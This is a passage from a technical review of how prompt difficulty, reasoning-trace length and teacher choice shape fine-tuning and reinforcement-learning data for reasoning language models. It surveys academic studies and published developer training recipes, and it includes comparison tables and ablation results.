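A simple formula, which is only an illustration, can produce this pattern. Suppose that a task of size T takes k equal steps, and that each step fails with probability c(T/k)² + ε. The first term is the risk of attempting too much in one step, and ε is the risk of a slip in any step. If one failure ruins the answer and failures are independent and rare, then

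$$\text{accuracy} \approx \exp\left(-\frac{cT^2}{k} - \varepsilon k\right), \qquad k^* = T\sqrt{\frac{c}{\varepsilon}},$$

where k* is the best number of steps. With cT² = 1 and ε = 0.01, accuracy is 59% with 2 steps, 82% with 10 and 59% with 50. Doubling the size of the task raises the best number from 10 to 20. A model that handles large steps better has a smaller c, and cutting c to a quarter lowers the best number to 5.

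The steady rise that Shen and colleagues found is compatible with an inverted U, because competition problems are hard and traces of 12,000 tokens may not have reached the peak for that model.

*Demystifying Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in LLMs* (2025) compares training on long and short responses as the total number of training tokens grows. Llama-3.1-8B kept improving when trained on long responses, passing 70% on Math500 with no sign of leveling off at 3.5 billion tokens. When trained on short responses, it leveled off early at a lower score. A larger token budget cannot explain this gap, but the choice of teacher could, because QwQ-32B-Preview wrote the long responses and Qwen2.5-Math-72B-Instruct wrote the short ones.

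The survey lists several studies showing that weaker models can also struggle to learn the patterns in long traces, along with remedies such as mixing in short solutions or using a smaller teacher. He and colleagues suggested that this is also why hard problems failed with very small models. If they are right, a hard prompt may suit a small model even when the available response does not.

### Two teachers, the same problems

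In *On the Role of Reasoning Patterns in the Generalization Discrepancy*, Li, Xi and colleagues (2026) held the prompts fixed and varied the teacher model. They had DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b solve about 500,000 hard mathematics problems, kept only correct traces, and fine-tuned four base models on each teacher's traces. The scores below are averages over five tests.

| Base model | DeepSeek-R1 traces (%) | gpt-oss-120b traces (%) |
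|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 49.5 | 54.6 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 71.5 | 76.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 29.5 | 50.5 |
| Qwen3 8B | 57.4 | 62.7 |

DeepSeek-R1's traces were longer, and the models fit them much better, with a final training loss of 0.2 to 0.3 compared with about 0.6. But every model performed worse after training on R1's traces. Neither longer training nor allowing longer responses during the test closed the gap.

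Li, Xi and colleagues attribute the result to how the two teachers reason. DeepSeek-R1 often switches ideas before developing the current one very far, while gpt-oss-120b follows a line of deduction. Much of DeepSeek-R1's text is also easy to predict, which lowers the average loss without teaching much. For example, if 90% of tokens have a loss of 0.05 and the rest have a loss of 1.6, the average is about 0.2. If the harder tokens make up 30% of the text, the average rises to about 0.5, although neither kind of token has become harder to predict.

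Two interventions support this account. Deleting random steps from DeepSeek-R1's traces did little harm, while deleting them from gpt-oss-120b's caused a large drop, so DeepSeek-R1's traces had more redundant steps. Removing the DeepSeek-R1 traces that branched most often raised accuracy by an average of 3.6 points.

The result contradicts the idea that more reasoning text is always better. It also complicates Zhang and colleagues' rule of choosing the responses to which the base model assigns the highest probability, since a long trace full of predictable text would score well. The strongest model is not always the best teacher either. Guha and colleagues found that training on QwQ-32B's traces gave a mathematics average of 71.6%, compared with 64.8% for DeepSeek-R1's, even though DeepSeek-R1 itself outscored QwQ-32B by 8 points on GPQA and 23 points on JEEBench, a test of science and mathematics.

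### What changes along with depth

None of these comparisons changes depth alone.

| Comparison | Held fixed | Changes along with depth |
|---|---|---|
| Li, Cao and colleagues, full or deleted thinking | Prompts and teacher | Length, total tokens and structure |
| Ye and colleagues, five grades of solution | Prompts | Author, length and structure |
| Ye and colleagues, three levels of problem | Teacher and number of examples | Difficulty, length and similarity to the test |
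| Shen and colleagues, 1,500 to 12,000 tokens | Number of examples and stated difficulty | Total tokens, and possibly structure |
| *Demystifying Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in LLMs*, long or short | Total tokens | Teacher and structure |
| Li, Xi and colleagues, two teachers | Prompts and correctness | Teacher, length and structure |

A cleaner experiment would use one teacher and edit its traces. For each problem, an editor could shorten a trace by cutting repeated checks, or lengthen it by adding repetition, while keeping the same steps. Doing this for easy and hard problems, with the same number of training tokens in every set, would show whether difficulty still matters at a given depth. Such edits can make a trace unnatural, so the researcher would also need control traces that are edited but keep their original length and steps.

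### Ordinary instructions and obedience

Almost all of this evidence comes from problems with a correct answer, where a long trace helps partly because the model can find and correct mistakes along the way. The benefit of deep responses therefore probably depends on whether the task leaves something to check. A birthday message offers few mistakes to catch, so a long trace may add little. A staff schedule with 18 requirements is closer to mathematics, because the model can check each requirement and reassign people when one fails.

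Reasoning learned from mathematics can carry over to other subjects. Training on LIMO's problems alone raised the Qwen model's GPQA score from 48.0% to 66.7% and improved its results on new Chinese-language exams, although the training set contained no Chinese. But *Supervised Fine-Tuning for Reasoning Large Language Models* also cites work in which fine-tuning on mathematics made models worse at general tasks. The paper suggests that the outcome depends on the strength of the base model, the quality of the traces and the amount of training.

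Models trained on long traces can also exceed limits set on their reasoning. When Muennighoff and colleagues told the s1 model how many tokens it could use for thinking, it stayed within the limit in only 40% of runs. When they instead limited the number of steps, at about 100 tokens each, it took fewer but longer steps. They could control the length reliably only by intervening during generation, either cutting the trace off or adding the word "Wait" to prolong it. They did not test whether the model followed such limits before fine-tuning, so training on traces may not be the cause.

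Li, Emad and colleagues compared kinds of response more directly by training one model only on full traces and another only on condensed answers. Each model largely kept to the kind of response it was trained on, even when told to respond differently. When told to answer directly without thinking, the full-trace model still wrote an average of 5,134 tokens, compared with 321 for the condensed-answer model. When told to think carefully, the condensed-answer model wrote just 541 tokens and became slightly less accurate.

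The training mixture with full traces for hard questions included instructions to answer directly and instructions to think, each paired with a matching response. The resulting model used 799 tokens under the first instruction and 7,562 under the second, and its accuracy with thinking was the highest of any version. In this experiment, long traces made models worse at following requests for brevity only when the training set contained no short responses to such requests.

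## What developers' published training recipes do

Companies and institutes that train widely used models choose their fine-tuning data at a much larger scale than most academic studies do, and several describe that data in technical reports. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google publish little about theirs, so most of the evidence comes from developers who release their models for anyone to download.

### How hard prompts get lost

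*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes scoring SFT examples for difficulty in two ways. Llama 3 tagged the purposes of each prompt, following InsTag, and rated conversations on a three-point scale. Meta's researchers then clustered similar conversations and selected from each cluster much as Deita does, ranking examples by quality score times difficulty score and skipping near-duplicates. An example that scored 2 for quality and 3 for difficulty would rank above a near-duplicate that scored 3 for quality and 1 for difficulty. An easy request could still be selected if it was unlike anything else in its cluster, so the method preserves coverage as well as favoring difficulty.

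Meta generated more than 2.7 million synthetic examples for programming alone. It does not report how the model would have performed without the difficulty scores.

Meta reports that a quality filter on Llama 3's training data accidentally removed hard prompts. An earlier version of the model graded programming responses for correctness and style, and Meta kept only those with full marks on both. Benchmark scores fell, which Meta attributes mainly to the loss of challenging prompts, whose responses failed most often. It then revised the responses to the hardest prompts until they passed, and describes the resulting balance of quality and difficulty as the best it found. Meta gives no figures, and the strict filter also made the dataset smaller, so difficulty may not explain the whole drop.

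For its *Seed-Coder* (2025) family of programming models, ByteDance had a model rate each example's difficulty within its field and discarded anything below 3 out of 10. But harder examples also contained more errors, so a quality filter removed many of them. To keep more of the hard examples, the team had a model write solutions together with tests, run the tests, and revise any solutions that failed until they passed or reached a limit on attempts.

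Keeping only correct responses can skew a dataset toward easy prompts even when every prompt keeps at least one response. For part of the data in *Olmo 3* (2025), the Allen Institute for AI sampled up to 16 responses to each programming prompt and kept those that passed tests. With 16 samples, a prompt with a 90% success rate would supply about 14 examples, and one with a 10% success rate only one or two. In *Magistral* (2025), Mistral corrected for this when collecting correct reasoning traces to fine-tune its smaller model. It limited the number of traces per problem and repeated problems with lower success rates more often.

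### Difficulty filters in supervised fine-tuning

Microsoft's Phi-4-reasoning, a 14-billion-parameter model, is the clearest case of a developer choosing SFT prompts for their difficulty. *Phi-4-reasoning Technical Report* (Abdin, Agarwal et al., 2025) describes a search for "teachable" prompts at the edge of what the base model could do. Many prompts had no verified answer, so the team used a strong model's most common answer as the reference and measured how often a weaker model, such as Phi-4, agreed with it. They kept prompts with a meaningful gap between the two models. They also had models rate the number and complexity of the reasoning steps each prompt required.

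A low agreement rate can also mean that the strong model is wrong, and the description includes no minimum rate below which prompts were discarded. The final set had over 1.4 million examples and 8.3 billion tokens, with responses from OpenAI's o3-mini. It had more than a thousand times as many examples as LIMO or s1, though all three sets exclude prompts that the base model or a similar one already handles well.

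Alibaba's Qwen team filtered prompts for its "cold start", a first round of SFT on long reasoning traces that prepares a model for reinforcement learning. According to the *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025), the team discarded every prompt that Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct could answer correctly without step-by-step reasoning. It then sampled several responses to each remaining prompt from QwQ-32B, a reasoning model. If at least one response was correct, the team removed those that were wrong, were repetitive or looked like guesses. It also balanced the prompts across subjects, then trained on a selected subset.

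The *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025) describes a model that takes images as well as text. Its developers wanted "an appropriate level of difficulty" in the cold-start data. One of their filters dropped mathematics problems that could be solved without the picture. This removes some easy problems, but its purpose is to make sure the model has to use the image.

Discarding easy prompts can leave many that even a stronger model fails to solve. *Closing the Data Loop* (2026) reports how many problems remained after OpenDataArena, a project that builds datasets rather than widely used models, filtered out the easiest and then the hardest. The project first removed every problem that the small model Qwen3-8B solved at least once in four attempts without extended reasoning, which left 815,300. It then removed problems that a stronger reasoning model failed on all five attempts, which left 459,600.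 The second filter therefore removed 44% of the problems that had passed the first. Those problems were unsolvable, ambiguous, incorrectly labeled or just too hard for the stronger model, and five failed attempts are too few to tell which.

NVIDIA filters by response length instead. For the models in *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026), released in October, it removed reasoning responses shorter than 5,000 tokens to concentrate on developed, multi-step reasoning. The effect of a fixed cutoff depends on how wordy the teacher model is, and NVIDIA had just replaced its main reasoning teacher with Kimi K3, which it describes as more concise. Performance had largely stopped improving after one pass over the old teacher's responses, but it kept improving over several passes with the new ones. The researchers suspect that a small model needs to see dense reasoning more than once.

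The same company's *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) reports that the first stage of SFT used 204,800 sequences, each packed with examples up to 294,912 tokens, or about 60 billion tokens in total.

### Large sets without a stated difficulty filter

Some developers list no difficulty filter for SFT. In *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026), the Chinese company StepFun describes removing personal information, unnatural mixtures of languages, and text that was repetitive, harmful or overlapped with benchmarks. The final set had 871,000 examples and 7.23 billion tokens, almost 10,000 times as much text as LIMA.

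The Allen Institute used about 2.27 million SFT examples for its 7-billion-parameter reasoning model. *Olmo 3* lists filters for licenses, unfinished reasoning, repetition, irrelevant topics and overlap with tests, but none for difficulty. However, more than 940,000 of the examples used prompts from OpenThoughts3, whose developers had already selected questions by difficulty rating or response length. The dataset also has far fewer than 2.27 million distinct prompts, because each mathematics problem from OpenThoughts3 appears up to 16 times with different responses.

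### Stricter filters in reinforcement learning

Developers filter for difficulty more strictly in reinforcement learning, where a prompt that a model always solves or always fails gives it nothing to learn from. *Magistral* has the most detailed account of this filtering. Mistral began with 699,000 mathematics problems and removed incomplete ones and those whose answers a program could not check, which left 501,000. Difficulty filtering then cut these to 38,000, or about one in thirteen.

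The researchers filtered the problems in two passes. They sampled 16 solutions to each problem from an existing model, Mistral Large 2, and removed the problems it never solved or solved too often. They used the rest to train a stronger 24-billion-parameter model, which then graded the whole original set. A single pass with the weaker model would have discarded difficult but solvable problems. They also removed problems where most of the stronger model's attempts agreed on an answer that differed from the reference answer, because the reference was probably wrong.

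Mistral's researchers write that reinforcement learning benefits from a small set of very clean, difficult problems, but that they found variety among prompts important for SFT on reasoning traces. They therefore added responses to a large, diverse set of prompts and kept the difficulty mixed. They do not publish the scores behind this conclusion, but it is a developer's direct statement that the best data differ between the two stages.

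The Allen Institute's filter was looser. It sampled eight responses to each prompt from the model it was about to train and removed prompts the model answered correctly at least six times (a success rate above 62.5%). About 105,000 prompts remained in the final mixture. During training, it also skipped any prompt whose responses all received the same reward. For its 32-billion-parameter model, the institute started from the prompts filtered for the smaller model, because repeating the process would have taken too much time and computing power.

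In *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025), NVIDIA removed only the prompts that its fine-tuned model solved every time. It then gradually shifted the mixture from prompts with high success rates to prompts with low ones, and remeasured the success rates once progress stalled. For financial research tasks in the Nemotron 3.5 models, NVIDIA used measured difficulty to decide whether a question went to SFT or to reinforcement learning.

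The table compares seven training stages from six of these developers. It includes the Chinese company Zhipu AI's model GLM-4.5, described in *GLM-4.5* (2025).

| Report | Stage | Size | Measure of difficulty | Easy prompts | Prompts never solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* | SFT | 2.7 million synthetic code examples, plus other data | Tags and a model's rating | Ranked below similar hard ones | No rule stated |
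| Abdin and colleagues | SFT | 1.4 million examples | Agreement with a strong model, rated steps | Removed | No rule stated |
| *GLM-4.5* | SFT | Millions of examples | Response length | Shortest half removed in an experiment | Removed where answers can be checked |
| *Step 3.5 Flash* | SFT | 871,000 examples | None listed | No rule stated | No rule stated |
| *Olmo 3* | SFT | 2.27 million examples | None listed | No rule stated | Removed for some code and constraint prompts |
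| *Olmo 3* | Reinforcement learning | 105,000 prompts | Success in 8 attempts | Removed above 62.5% | Skipped during training |
| *Magistral* | Reinforcement learning | 38,000 mathematics problems | Success in 16 attempts | Removed | Removed |

### Ablations of the difficulty filter

Few developers publish an ablation of difficulty filtering, an experiment that removes the filtering to see how much it contributed. The one most relevant to SFT is from Zhipu AI. Its researchers removed the half of their prompts with the shortest responses, and results in mathematics and science improved by 2% to 4%. Generating four responses to each remaining prompt added another 1% to 2%.

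This is good evidence that a developer can discard many prompts with short responses and still improve a model's reasoning. It is weaker evidence about difficulty, because the researchers used response length to decide which prompts were hard. The remaining examples therefore had longer responses, and Shen and colleagues argue that long traces are what help. The researchers also compared the filtered set with the full set, not with a random half, and in some selection experiments a random half has beaten the full set too. The reported gains are only for mathematics and science, so they don't show how the filter would affect ordinary conversation. The second result favors size, since it came from adding more responses to the same prompts.

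*SWE-Master* (2026), a study of agents that fix problems in software projects, offers a cleaner comparison. It fine-tuned one model on successful attempts drawn at random, and another only on successful attempts at problems where other attempts had failed. This filter raised the share of test problems solved from 54.2% to 57.8%. The two models took almost the same number of steps and wrote about the same amount of reasoning, so longer responses do not explain the gain.

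Both training sets contained only successful attempts, so neither could include problems that were never solved. The improvement must therefore come from leaving out the problems that were always solved, apart from any chance difference between the two runs. This is one result for a specialized programming agent, and it may not apply to a general assistant.

Zhipu AI also tested difficulty in reinforcement learning, using a smaller experimental model. One run continued on moderately difficult problems, and its score on the 2024 AIME leveled off. Another kept improving after it switched to problems with verified answers that the model had failed in all of 8 attempts but solved at least once in 512. For *Nemotron 3 Nano*, NVIDIA compared an easy-to-hard schedule with random sampling and found that learning was stable across subjects with the schedule. This comparison tested the order of the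 prompts, not whether to remove the easy ones.

The published experiments for the other recipes do not measure the effect of filtering prompts. Abdin and colleagues call careful prompt selection crucial, but their account of the data and training does not compare selected prompts with unfiltered ones. They do report that adding rewritten mathematics problems with short, checkable answers raised AIME scores by 3% to 10%. Mistral's ablations cover topics such as batch size and transfer between mathematics and programming. NVIDIA gives no comparison for its 5,000-token cutoff.

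The Allen Institute compared sources of SFT data by adding as many as 100,000 examples from each to a base set of 100,000. Adding one general reasoning source raised the average score from 39.2 to 47.3, and adding a set of prompts with constraints raised the IFEval score from 35.7% to 70.4%. Each addition changed the training set's size, subjects and probably difficulty, so the gains cannot be attributed to any one of these changes.

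### Using size and difficulty together

In practice, developers pursue both dataset size and difficulty. Microsoft selected prompts at the edge of its model's ability and still trained on 1.4 million examples. Zhipu AI removed the prompts with the shortest responses, then generated more responses to the rest. Both companies started with far more prompts than they needed, so they could filter strictly. A developer with only 5,000 prompts would lose much more coverage by discarding half of them.

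These models' success is poor evidence for any single ingredient, because developers change many things at once. Phi-4-reasoning scored over 50 points higher than Phi-4 on the 2025 AIME, but it was also trained on a strong teacher's long reasoning traces and could write much longer responses. Nemotron 3.5 Super had a new teacher, a trillion tokens of further training before SFT, and several rounds of reinforcement learning. Olmo 3's 7-billion-parameter model reached 57.6% on the 2025 AIME after SFT alone. Its developers didn't apply their own difficulty filter, although many of its prompts came from a source that had already been filtered.
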